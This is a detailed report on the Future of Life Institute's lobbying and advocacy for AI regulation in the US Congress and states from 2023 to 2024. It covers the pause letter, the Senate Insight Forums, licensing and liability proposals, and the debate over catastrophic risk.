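# The Future of Life Institute's Advocacy in the US Congress and State Legislatures, 2023 to 2025

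## The Future of Life Institute and the ways to influence American AI law

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is an American nonprofit that campaigns for government regulation of advanced artificial intelligence. From 2023 to 2025 it urged Congress to license the most capable AI systems and to make their developers liable for harm. It backed SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and in 2025 it fought a proposal in Congress to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws.

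### Origins and money

Five people founded FLI in 2014: the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, the UC Santa Cruz cosmologist Anthony Aguirre, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the AI researcher Victoria Krakovna and the psychologist Meia Chita-Tegmark. All five still sit on its board. Volunteers ran it at first, and Krakovna coordinated them, according to FLI's *About us* page.

The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) early work had little to do with legislatures. Its *Our history* timeline lists mostly conferences, research grants, awards and films before 2023. In 2015, FLI gathered AI researchers in Puerto Rico and opened a grant program for AI safety with money from Elon Musk. A 2017 conference at Asilomar, California, led to the Asilomar AI Principles, an early list of commitments for responsible development. FLI also organized 3,700 scientists in support of the United Nations treaty banning nuclear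 weapons and made *Slaughterbots*, a short film against autonomous weapons. One exception came in August 2018, when California's legislature unanimously endorsed the Asilomar principles in a nonbinding resolution.

FLI gained its early experience with AI regulation mostly in Europe. In 2020 it wrote to ask the European Commission to plan for future AI capabilities and resist industry lobbying, and in March 2022 Tegmark testified in the European Parliament on general-purpose AI. FLI drew wide public attention in the United States a year later with an open letter calling for a pause in training the largest AI models.

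In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave FLI an unconditional donation then worth about $665 million. FLI draws its budget from the resulting endowment and takes no donations from AI companies, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*. The policy team and the board set FLI's positions, and Tallinn, as a board member, is the only donor who takes part. FLI's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) lists income of about $85,000 for the year and spending of $17.4 million, of which $5.3 million went to policy research, outreach and advocacy in the United States, in Europe and at the UN.

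Spending rose to $46.2 million in 2025, more than half of it grants to other charities. The Future of Life Institute's audited *Financial Statements* show that nearly all of that year's revenue came from one related nonprofit, the Lightcone Foundation, on whose board Aguirre also sits. FLI's net assets at the end of the year were only $4.3 million, so whatever remains of Buterin's gift must mostly be held outside FLI. With this kind of funding, FLI has no sponsors to please, but it also has no large dues-paying membership to cite when a senator asks whom it represents. This may be part of why its campaigns rely so heavily on polls and coalition letters.

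### The people

Tegmark was FLI's public voice in Washington for most of this period. The Future of Life Institute's *2023 Annual Report* (2025) and its report for 2024 list him as president and Aguirre as executive director. The Singapore Conference on AI's *Max TEGMARK* (2025) still listed Tegmark as FLI's president in April 2025. By 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *Our people* page listed Tegmark as founder and chair, and Aguirre as president and chief executive.

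Mark Brakel is FLI's global director of policy. He was director of policy in 2024 and still held that title in April 2025, according to SCAI's *Mark BRAKEL* (2025). Before joining FLI, he advised the Dutch government and served as a diplomat in Iraq.

The other two recurring figures, chief government affairs officer Jason Van Beek and head of U.S. policy Michael Kleinman, came later. Neither appears on FLI's staff list for 2024, when Landon Klein was director of U.S. policy. Van Beek brought Senate connections useful for lobbying. He joined the Senate staff in 2005 after working on the 2004 campaign of John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and handled consumer protection and investigations while Thune chaired the Commerce Committee, according to the International Association of Privacy Professionals' profile *Jason Van Beek*. His last Senate post was general counsel to Thune, according to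 the Future of Life Institute's *Jason Van Beek* page, and Thune became majority leader in January 2025. Kleinman had worked on AI policy at Meta and, before that, directed work on technology and human rights at Amnesty International USA, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Michael Kleinman* page.

The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) 2024 staff list contains no post devoted to the American states. By 2026, FLI had a chief state affairs officer, a state engagement specialist, a labor organizer and a liaison to American faith groups.

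### How a bill becomes federal law

Any member of the House or the Senate can introduce a bill. It then goes to the committee that covers its subject, where most bills go no further because the committee's chair never schedules a vote. A chair who wants a bill to move will usually hold a hearing and then a markup, a meeting at which members amend the text and vote on sending it to the full chamber. The majority party's leaders decide whether the full chamber takes it up. Passing the House takes a simple majority. In the Senate, most bills first need 60 of the 100 senators to agree to end debate, so a minority can block them. Both chambers must pass the same text before it goes to the president, who can sign or veto it. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

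Congressional committees protect their jurisdiction, and AI falls under many of them, including those responsible for commerce, the judiciary, defense and energy. Even party leaders tend to defer to committees. In May 2024, the Senate AI Working Group, four senators led by Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, published a roadmap for AI policy but offered no bill. The group encouraged the Appropriations Committee to work with the "relevant committees of jurisdiction" on emergency funding for AI research. Persuading a famous senator is therefore only a start for an advocate, since a committee chair with other priorities can let the idea lapse without voting against it.

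Lawmakers use the term "must-pass" for the few bills that Congress is under strong pressure to pass. The main ones are the annual spending bills, without which parts of the government shut down, and the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), an annual defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. Sponsors of unrelated measures try to attach them to these bills because opponents then have to hold up soldiers' pay or the whole federal budget to stop them. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which set up coordination of federal AI research, passed as part of the NDAA for fiscal year 2021. Another route is budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass budget bills by simple majority but restricts provisions that do not concern the budget.

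Leaders settle much of the content of such bills in private, often in the last days before a vote. They can add or remove a provision in an afternoon, so advocates who want to catch these changes need to know the staff in the leadership offices.

### Preemption and the states

Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, which lawyers call preemption. Congress can preempt state law expressly by stating in a statute that states may not regulate some matter. Courts can also infer preemption when a company cannot obey both laws or when federal rules cover a field so fully that they leave no room for state law. Federal agencies can preempt state law too, within the powers that Congress has given them. A president cannot cancel a state law by order just because he or she opposes it.

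How preemption affects the public depends on what Congress puts in place of the state rules. Some federal statutes set a minimum and let states go further, while others set a single national standard. Congress can also forbid state action without supplying a rule of its own. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, for example, barred new state taxes on internet access for three years, and Congress kept extending the ban until it made it permanent in 2016. The moratorium on state AI laws that Congress debated in 2025 was a ban of this type, which explains much of the controversy. Companies that operate nationwide reasonably prefer one set of rules to fifty, but because there was no federal AI safety law, critics could answer that the moratorium offered no national rules to replace the state ones.

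States can make law on safety, consumer protection and liability without permission from Washington. Most have no equivalent of the Senate's 60-vote hurdle, and one party often controls both legislative chambers and the governor's office. So when Congress stalls, bills move in the states. In its June 2024 newsletter, *California Pushes for AI Legislation*, FLI argued that SB 1047 could set a precedent for the whole country because so many of the largest AI companies are based in California. A developer will rarely build one version of a model for California and another for Ohio, so a rule in one big state can change practice everywhere. This reach is also the industry's best argument for federal preemption, since it lets California legislators make policy for people who never voted for them.

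### Ways of being heard

Advocates reach lawmakers through several channels, which differ in who is listening and in what happens to a person who gets the facts wrong.

Testimony at a congressional hearing is the most formal way to influence AI law. A committee invites a witness, its members ask questions in public, and the exchange and the witness's prepared statement enter the official record. The committee may put witnesses under oath, and lying to Congress can be a crime even without an oath. For example, the U.S. Senate (2023) record of a Judiciary subcommittee hearing on July 25, 2023, contains statements from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

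In October 2023, Tegmark attended the innovation session of the AI Insight Forums, nine closed meetings that Schumer and three other senators held with invited experts late that year. These were not committee hearings, and participants did not testify under oath. FLI published his recommendations in *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum* (Tegmark, 2023), but the public cannot check whether or how the senators questioned him about them. Briefings work in much the same way. In April 2024, Tegmark briefed members of the House AI task force on deepfakes, and FLI describes him as the first civil society leader to do so.

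FLI can issue press statements without an invitation, and they reach lawmakers mainly through reporters. *FLI Statement on Senate AI Roadmap* (Tegmark, 2024) came out within a day or so of the roadmap's release in May 2024 and praised the four senators for taking a step toward legislation. Such statements are good evidence of FLI's position on a given date, but they don't show that any legislator read them.

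Coalition letters give up detail to gain signatures. In 2024, more than 45 technology organizations, companies and safety groups wrote to the leaders of the Senate Commerce Committee in support of a bill to make the federal AI Safety Institute permanent. The committee publicized the letter in its press release *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute*. A letter with that many signatures shows a chair that a vote will have support, but seldom shows which signatory did the work behind it.

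In everyday use, lobbying means asking officials in person to support or oppose something. Federal law requires paid lobbyists to register once they make more than one contact for a client and spend at least a fifth of their time for that client on lobbying, if the money involved exceeds set minimums. They or their firms must then file quarterly reports. The filings collected in ProPublica's *Lobbying by Future of Life Institute* list three lobbyists, all former congressional aides. One of them, Tony Samp, had been senior policy adviser to Senator Martin Heinrich, who later helped Schumer run the AI forums. This connection may have helped the institute get an invitation, but the filings do not record who arranged invitations.

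The bills in those filings start with the government spending act for 2021. Most are spending bills for commerce and science agencies, and the others include Schumer's 2021 bill on technological competition with China. None was mainly about regulating AI. One, H.R. 4346, is listed as the Supreme Court Security Funding Act of 2022, but Congress replaced the bill's original text and it became the CHIPS and Science Act, which provided large subsidies for semiconductors and research. A bill's title in a lobbying report can therefore be misleading about what the client wanted.

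Issue advertising addresses the public rather than officials. An issue ad argues about a policy without telling people how to vote in an election, though it may ask viewers to call their senator about a bill. Federal lobbying registration covers contacts with federal officials, so it largely excludes issue advertising. It entirely excludes state lobbying, which states track in their own registers.

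### What tax law lets a charity do

FLI is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. It pays no federal income tax, and its donors can deduct their gifts. In return, the law bars it from supporting or opposing candidates for office and limits how much it can lobby.

A 501(c)(3) charity may never support or oppose a candidate for public office, or fund those who do. It can publish what legislators said about AI or run a nonpartisan candidate forum, but it cannot tell voters to punish a senator for a vote.

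Charities may lobby, but by default lobbying may not form a "substantial part" of their activities, a phrase the tax code leaves undefined. They can instead choose a test based on spending, which lets a charity spend on lobbying 20 percent of its first $500,000 of charitable spending, 15 percent of the next $500,000, 10 percent of the next $500,000 and 5 percent of the rest, up to $1 million a year. A charity reaches that ceiling once its charitable spending hits $17 million, so one with a budget like FLI's in 2025 would have a limit of $1 million under this test. No more than a quarter of the allowance can go to grassroots lobbying, meaning appeals to the public to contact legislators about specific legislation. A charity that overspends pays a 25 percent tax on the excess, and one that overspends heavily over four years can lose its tax exemption.

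These limits restrict FLI less than they seem to, because the definition of lobbying is narrow. It covers attempts to influence legislation, in Congress or in the states, but not regulations or executive orders. The spending test also excludes nonpartisan research that presents the facts fully, and advice that a committee has requested in writing. So FLI can publish a long analysis of AI risk, or warn the public about superintelligence on television, without necessarily using any of its allowance. An ad that names a bill and gives a senator's phone number would count as lobbying. A mass-media ad in the two weeks before a vote on a highly publicized bill can count even without the phone number.

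Charities that want more freedom often work with a sister organization under section 501(c)(4). Such an organization can lobby without a cap and do some election work, but its donors cannot deduct their gifts. One of the Future of Life Institute's related organizations is named Future of Life Action and Research, but the name does not establish its tax status.

### The terms in the bills

Most of the laws FLI has supported apply only to some AI systems, and the dispute is often over which ones. In his forum statement, Tegmark distinguished "narrow" AI from general-purpose AI systems. Narrow AI is built for one task or field, such as reading mammograms. General-purpose systems can do many kinds of task, including some that their designers did not plan for; a single chatbot might write code, draft contracts and answer chemistry questions. Tegmark argued that existing agencies can often handle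 narrow AI, because a medical regulator already knows medicine, but that a general-purpose system doesn't fit within any one agency's field.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Since the frontier moves, a statute needs something it can measure, and legislators have mostly reached for the developer's costs, its revenue, or training compute. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. For the usual kind of language model there is a simple approximation:

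training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from, often a short word or part of one. For each token, the model first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more operations per parameter, which brings the total to six.

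Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Its largest version has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, the training took roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, well below the threshold of 10²⁶ that several bills have set. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach that threshold with a model of the same size.

Lawmakers favor training compute as a measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do. But it is a rough proxy for capability. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and for those the formula for estimating compute should count only the active parameters. Training compute also excludes the computation a finished model does while working through a problem. As training methods improve, developers can get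 the same capability from fewer operations, so a fixed threshold that covers only the leading models in one year can miss equally capable models a few years later.

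## 2023: the pause letter and the Senate's AI forums

FLI opened its 2023 campaign by appealing to AI companies rather than Congress. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated March 22, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 about a week earlier. FLI wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. If the labs could not agree on a pause quickly, it wanted governments to impose one.

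### What the letter asked for

During the pause, labs and outside experts would write shared safety rules, and independent auditors would check that the labs followed them. FLI said that systems built under the rules had to be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard of proof in a criminal trial. It cited the OECD's AI principles as precedent in a footnote, but they set a much lower standard, requiring only that systems pose no unreasonable safety risk.

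The pause FLI proposed would have let labs keep making their existing systems safer, more accurate and easier to understand. FLI pointed out that society had already held back other technologies, such as human cloning and gain-of-function research (experiments that can make a pathogen more dangerous). But some of the world's richest companies were competing to build the next GPT-4, whereas nobody was making much money from human cloning.

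In the letter, FLI also listed what governments should put in place during the proposed six-month pause: new regulatory authorities for AI, tracking of powerful systems and large pools of computing power, watermarks to distinguish real from synthetic content, auditing and certification, liability for harm, and public funding for safety research. This list was the most useful part of the letter for legislators, though it got less attention than the pause. It included most of what FLI asked of Congress over the rest of the year.

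The letter had more than 1,100 signatories when Kahn (2023) reported on it for Fortune on March 29. They included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, whose company Stability AI was an AI developer. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the field's best-known academics, also signed. FLI later said that more than 30,000 experts, researchers, industry figures and other leaders had signed. But it had invited readers to add their names through its website, so the total is better evidence of how widely the letter spread than of what experts thought.

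No leading lab announced a pause. On May 30 the Future of Life Institute (2023) complained that there had been no hint of even a slowdown and that competition had, if anything, intensified.

### How Congress took it up

Senators noticed the letter at once, but they mostly disliked its main request. On the day the letter made the news, Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican and a leader of the Senate's AI caucus, responded that he wanted to hold AI to the same standards of ethics and privacy as other activities, according to Fox News' *Elon Musk's call to pause AI developments 'exactly correct'*. Three weeks later, on April 19, he raised the letter at a hearing of the Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity. All three witnesses answered that a pause would be neither feasible nor militarily advisable, according to Defense Daily's *SASC Cybersecurity Panel Witnesses Push Back Against Suggestion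 of Pause*. Fox News reported that their main worry was that China would keep developing AI while the United States paused.

This objection had some merit. FLI had written that the pause must include all key actors, but it offered no way to bring in a Chinese lab or check on one. Rounds opposed a pause, and his opposition mattered more than most senators' because he was one of the four hosts of the AI Insight Forums that fall.

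Licensing fared better. On May 16, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard from witnesses including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The law firm Akin Gump (2023) told its clients that the witnesses favored licensing and transparency requirements and that members called for a federal agency. Senators were much less sure about the details. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said that guardrails were a good idea but that nobody knew what they should be, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Threats Confront Eager Congress Grappling With Learning Curve* (2023).

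*Policymaking in the Pause*, published by the Future of Life Institute (FLI) on April 12, 2023, made seven recommendations. The most far-reaching concerned computing power, which FLI considered easier to police than talent, data or algorithms because a few firms supply the specialized chips. Developers would have to complete a risk assessment before governments let them use large amounts of computing power. Chip sellers and cloud companies would have to verify their customers' identities, and software built into the chips would alert regulators to unauthorized training runs.

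In the paper, FLI also called for developers of general-purpose AI systems to face strict liability, which means legal responsibility for harm even when the developer took reasonable care. An injured person could seek full damages from either the developer or a company it had authorized to use its system. In response to the leak of Meta's LLaMA model that March, FLI proposed that developers put hidden marks in their models to trace leaks. It asked governments that set up national AI labs to reserve at least a quarter of the resources for safety research. FLI conceded that all this might not be achievable within six months.

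Federal agencies were consulting the public on AI at the same time. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, asked how to hold AI developers accountable and received roughly 1,447 written comments (NTIA, 2023). It is unclear whether FLI sent one.

### The hearing of July 25

The same Judiciary subcommittee met again on July 25, 2023, to discuss principles for regulation. That day FLI issued a press statement by its executive director. Aguirre (2023), in *US Senate Hearing 'Oversight of AI'*, set out five things that effective oversight would include:

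1. legal and technical means for the federal government to impose an immediate pause on AI more powerful than GPT-4
2. registration of large groups of computing resources
3. a rigorous process for auditing the risks and biases of AI systems
4. licenses for deploying powerful systems, which developers could get only by proving them safe, secure and ethical
5. clear red lines for risks that are intolerable under any circumstances

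The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), lists three witnesses: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Bengio and Russell. Aguirre was not among them. The table of contents lists no submission from FLI, and the only outside document it lists is a Wall Street Journal article that Hawley submitted.

Even so, the senators heard much of FLI's program from people who had signed its letter. Bengio asked for licenses, independent audits and limits on systems with unacceptable risks. Russell supported licensing, third-party testing and a national agency, and suggested that regulators force companies to recall systems that broke the rules. He also told the senators that there was no real tradeoff between safety and innovation, an argument Tegmark would develop in October. The subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, had listed licensing and independent testing among possible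 rules before the witnesses spoke. He presented these ideas as the product of earlier hearings, and others had argued for them since at least May, so FLI's contribution to them is impossible to measure.

Blumenthal was dismissive of a pause. He said some experts wanted one, but "I don't think it's going to happen", and he compared the industry to a gold rush with hardly any law enforcement. Aguirre overstated his case when he wrote that the world's leading experts agreed on a pause. Many did, but Amodei, testifying that afternoon, asked for mandatory safety tests before release and did not ask anyone to stop training.

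Amodei also said that the science of testing AI systems was in its infancy, and that without good measurements a regulator's approval would be a rubber stamp, which is a problem for any licensing scheme. But FLI's fourth principle requires the developer to prove safety, so if nobody knows how to prove it, nobody gets a license. I suspect that much of the later argument over licensing is about whether this is caution, as supporters would say, or a ban, as opponents would.

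No one from FLI testified at the July 25 hearing. There is no confirmed case of FLI testimony at any other formal hearing from 2023 to 2025, but it can't be ruled out without a complete check of committee witness lists. The Washington Examiner's *Organizer of AI 'pause' letter warns Congress is not moving fast enough* described Tegmark as one of 23 experts asked to "testify" in October 2023, but that event was a closed forum, not a hearing.

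### The AI Insight Forums

Schumer announced the forums in June 2023, arguing that ordinary committee hearings could not keep up with AI. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023), published on the website Tech Policy Press, covers all nine. The first, on September 13, brought Musk, Altman, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and 19 others to the Capitol. More than 65 senators came but could not ask questions. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, called closed sessions for tech giants a terrible precedent. When Schumer asked whether government needed a role in regulating AI, every participant raised a hand. The question was broad enough that a participant could have had either a licensing agency or a research grant in mind.

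Tegmark took part in the second session, on October 24, which dealt with innovation. Miller lists 21 participants, including the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and John Doerr, the economist Tyler Cowen, the heads of the NAACP and the Center for Democracy and Technology, and Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The session lasted three hours, so each participant would have had less than nine minutes even if no senator had spoken.

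Industry participants mostly talked about federal research money, and the sharpest disagreement was over how much regulation was reasonable. Tegmark told the Washington Examiner afterward that he had tried to bring up superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities, and that a fellow speaker had recommended leaving it out. He was grateful for the bipartisan mood but said Congress now had to pass laws.

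### Tegmark's three kinds of AI

In his written statement, Tegmark first tried to undo the impression from the pause letter that FLI was against AI. He divided AI into three categories: narrow systems, controllable general-purpose systems, and uncontrollable general-purpose systems, or superintelligence. He described the controllable general-purpose systems as about as capable as the brightest people, and perhaps more capable in some fields. Superintelligence far exceeds people at virtually all cognitive tasks and therefore, he wrote, "by definition cannot be understood or effectively controlled".

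He argued that the first two categories could deliver nearly all the benefits anyone had yet conceived, with several decades of accelerating growth, so the country would lose little by declining the third. He cited only unnamed "experts" for the size of those benefits.

The definition of the third category also combines two separate questions, how capable a system is and whether people can control it. Many AI researchers hope to build systems that are far more capable than people and still controllable. Tegmark's scheme has no place for such a system, though he seems to allow for one later in the statement, where he says regulators should license no uncontrollable AI "at least until" they can be absolutely certain of adequate safeguards. He also gives no test for telling in advance whether a planned model would fall into the second category or the third, which is what a licensing official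 would most need to know.

His appeal to recent history suited the audience better. He wrote that social media companies had deployed powerful recommendation algorithms that nobody understood well, and that polarization and harm to mental health followed. Senators of both parties had made much the same point in July, when Blumenthal, Hawley, Klobuchar and Blackburn all regretted how slowly Congress had acted on social media.

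### Did Three Mile Island kill nuclear power?

The session was about innovation, so Tegmark argued that regulation could help it. He pointed to aviation and medicine, where federal agencies oversee successful industries. He wrote that better oversight of equipment, training and emergency procedures would probably have prevented the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. The accident turned the public against nuclear power and led to reactive rules that made new plants too expensive, and the government authorized no new ones for more than 30 years. An AI catastrophe, he argued, could do the same to AI. FLI had made a similar comparison in April, when it quoted Russell on Chernobyl's effect on the global nuclear industry.

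The 30-year gap is real, since federal regulators approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012. But historians put the start of the decline before the accident. J. Samuel Walker, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's longtime official historian, describes an industry already in a slump by the mid-1970s. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 but only about a dozen from 1975 through 1978, and they later canceled all of those dozen. Electricity demand was growing more slowly than they had forecast, interest rates were high, and construction kept running over budget. After the accident, utilities went on finishing plants they had already begun, and the number of working reactors rose from about 70 in 1979 to more than 110 in 1990, so the accident did not shutter the industry, as Tegmark had said it did.

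A more awkward problem with the example is that nuclear power in 1979 was already one of the most heavily licensed industries in the country. Every reactor needed separate federal permits for construction and operation, and the reactor that melted down had both. The accident is therefore poor evidence that licensing prevents disasters. Critics of nuclear regulation would add that tightening safety rules had helped push up costs even before 1979. Tegmark could fairly reply that the regulators had neglected operator training, a failing that the presidential commission on the accident criticized at length.

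A narrower version of Tegmark's argument is sound. The accident hardened public opposition, and regulators ordered expensive changes to plants already under construction. Tegmark said that engineers at the reactor's designer, Babcock & Wilcox, had spotted a problem before the accident but that the company had not told its customers. This supports a duty to report safety incidents at least as well as it supports licensing.

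### The five recommendations

Tegmark ended with five requests to the federal government. The first and strongest was for licensing. Highly capable general-purpose systems, and narrow systems for high-risk uses such as critical infrastructure, would need independent audits and a license before deployment. Auditors would examine a developer's safety and security plans before training and the finished system before release, and monitoring would continue afterward, as it does for drugs. The developer would have to prove the system suitable and show that its benefits outweighed its risks. Regulators could also restrict publication of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a developer cannot take them back once they are public.

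Second, Tegmark wanted mandatory cybersecurity standards for developers of advanced AI, to keep foreign adversaries from stealing American models. Companies would register large purchases or leases of computing hardware, as well as large training runs, so that the standards could be enforced.

The third request was for a central federal authority to monitor and regulate general-purpose systems and advise the agencies that would continue to handle narrow AI.

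Fourth, developers of advanced general-purpose systems would be liable for harm these systems caused. Tegmark also wanted Congress to make clear that Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, does not cover text or images that an AI system generates. Blumenthal and Hawley had already introduced a bill on that point. The fifth request, more federal money for safety research and ways to measure AI risks, was probably the least controversial.

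FLI's position had shifted over seven months:

| Measure | Pause letter, March | Policy paper, April | Aguirre, July | Tegmark, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Six months or more, by labs or governments | Supported, but not one of the seven recommendations | Federal power to impose one | Not requested; no license for uncontrollable AI |
| Approval before release | Auditing and certification | Certification by outside auditors | License | Audits and license |
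| Computing power | Tracking of large pools | Risk assessment before access | Registration | Registration of hardware and training runs |
| Liability | Yes | Strict | Not mentioned | Yes, standard not specified |
| Safety research money | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first row shows the biggest change. By October FLI had stopped asking Congress for a temporary halt to frontier AI development and was asking for an open-ended ban on one kind of system, within an ordinary-looking licensing scheme. This was easier to defend at a forum where at least one host opposed a pause, although for a company trying to build superintelligence it was harsher than a six-month pause. FLI left the details of licensing and liability to its 2024 proposals.

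A day after the forum, FLI restated the licensing proposal with Encode Justice, a youth organization with nearly 900 members, in *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, addressed to the four forum hosts and four House members. It backed a "tiered" federal regime similar to one that Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed, with the strictest scrutiny for the most capable models. Independent evaluators would look for discrimination and behavioral manipulation as well as loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction. Advocates for people whom AI already harms often saw talk of extinction as a distraction, so the alliance made political sense. The two groups told Congress that one licensing law could serve both causes.

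The two groups suggested an agency like the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, an odd model because that agency does not license cars before sale. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the agency investigates defects and orders recalls. The Food and Drug Administration, which Tegmark had cited the day before, is much closer to what the groups described.

### Is catastrophic risk real?

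People at the forums disagreed with FLI in both directions. Most of this argument came at the eighth forum, on December 6, which Schumer devoted to long-term risks and "doomsday scenarios". No one from FLI was among the 17 listed participants, though Bengio and Russell were there. According to Miller, Schumer began by giving everyone thirty seconds to state their p(doom), meaning their estimated probability that advanced AI ends in catastrophe, and a matching "p(hope)".

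The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that has studied the control of advanced AI since 2000, went well beyond FLI. In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, Bourgon (2023) argued that developers grow modern AI systems more than they design them and cannot explain why the systems act as they do. He said that if anyone built smarter-than-human AI with so little understanding, people would lose control of it, and the most likely result would be human extinction.

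Like Tegmark, Bourgon wanted a federal office that could license frontier AI. But he thought American rules alone would drive development abroad, so he asked the United States to lead a coalition of countries that would neither build nor allow smarter-than-human AI until scientists broadly agreed it was safe. Export controls would keep advanced chips from everyone else. Congress could start with a registry of these chips' locations, owners and purposes. Eventually, he wanted governments to explore confining frontier hardware to a limited number of closely monitored sites, with no exceptions for any country's military.

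This answers the question Rounds had asked in April about competitors more completely than FLI did, but it is also far harder to carry out. Bourgon admitted that it would take unprecedented global coordination. FLI later moved closer to his position, calling in 2025 for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, took the opposite position. A week before he sat in the same forum as Tegmark, Marc Andreessen published a manifesto arguing that AI could save lives and that a pause that caused deaths would be "a form of murder", according to Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023). His partner Martin Casado attended the eighth forum. In *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023), he wrote that people who predicted the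 end of humanity usually offered "minimal or no data". He saw the real dangers in regulation, arguing that large companies would use licensing to shut out startups, that limits on open-source AI would hurt security and university research, and that the United States could lose its lead to China.

Casado had a point about data, because nobody can measure how often superintelligence causes disaster. The case for the risk rests on argument and on extrapolation from weaker systems, which leaves the probability uncertain but not necessarily zero. His worry about licensing also deserved an answer, since a company with a large legal department can handle an audit more easily than one with five employees. The only answer in Tegmark's statement was to limit the rules to highly capable systems and high-risk uses.

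Casado was wrong, however, when he told the senators that recent advances had solved the "black box" problem, the difficulty of explaining how AI models reach their conclusions. He used this claim to argue that open-source models were safe. Russell had testified in July that the internal workings of these systems were still a mystery, and Tegmark, who did research on the subject, had written in October that much work remained. Casado later conceded that his claim was false.

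Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, compared fears of "God-like AI" with the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a giant particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and swallow the Earth (Omaar 2023). It did not, and stopping physics research over that fear would have been a mistake. But physicists knew before they switched the machine on that cosmic rays had been producing more energetic collisions in the atmosphere for billions of years without harm. AI developers have no comparably strong reason for confidence.

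Omaar did not go as far as Casado. She wrote that policymakers would have to contend with the possible risks because experts disagreed and policymakers could not tell which of them was right. She proposed an institute, modeled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, that would work out how to recognize human-level AI, watch for it and plan a response. Companies would take part voluntarily. The institute would at least give the government some warning, but it would have no power to stop anyone from building such AI.

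Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and investor, held views closer to Casado's. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), he dismissed "vastly overhyped fears of catastrophe".

To explain the split, Russell told Miller that several people had put their p(doom) at zero and that they were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in AI. The observation is reasonable, but it doesn't settle who was right, because people who think AI is safe are more likely to invest in it, and the nonprofits that warn of catastrophe depend on donors who share the worry. Russell made a better point when he said that the skeptics were entitled to their doubts if they knew how to keep such systems under control, but that nobody in the room claimed to know.

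Schumer told reporters that the morning's panelists had been calmer than many of the experts who warned of danger to civilization, according to the Washington Examiner's *'Doomsday' artificial intelligence*. The forums ended that afternoon with a session on national security, and Rounds said it was now time for the committees to step in. The four hosts had introduced one bill together in October, around the time of Tegmark's session. It would have ordered several reports on AI and set up a program to pay outsiders for finding flaws in AI systems.

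## 2024: proposals to the Senate on licensing and liability

The four senators who hosted the AI Insight Forums published their conclusions on May 15, 2024, in a 31-page roadmap. Their most concrete recommendation was to raise federal spending on non-defense AI innovation to at least $32 billion a year as soon as possible, a figure they took from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. On regulation, they mostly asked other senators to consider the issue.

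### What the senators left to committees

The Senate AI Working Group referred most regulatory questions to "the relevant committees". It encouraged them to consider whether AI companies and users needed new liability standards, to work out when the government should require models to be evaluated before release, and to decide when, if ever, to put export controls on powerful systems. It also wanted them to define artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, and to estimate how likely and how dangerous it was. Forum participants had suggested sorting risky systems by training compute, number of parameters or use. The senators preferred to sort them by capability but named no threshold.

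Three lawyers at Covington & Burling, Fechner, Shapanka and Klein (2024), noted in *Bipartisan Senate AI Roadmap Released* that the senators had not even contemplated a comprehensive AI law. IAPP's *U.S. Senate AI working group releases roadmap* found "minimal calls for explicit guardrails". IBM's chief executive and other industry figures praised the roadmap, but most of the reactions that Miller and Hendrix (2024) collected in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* were critical. Tegmark was friendlier than most, calling the roadmap a good step but asking for faster action.

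On the day the roadmap came out, the Senate Rules Committee approved three bills on AI in elections, as Fechner and colleagues reported. Two were binding: a ban on deceptive deepfakes and a disclosure rule for political ads. Both had started with Republican support, but no Republican on the committee voted for them, and neither was likely to get 60 votes on the Senate floor.

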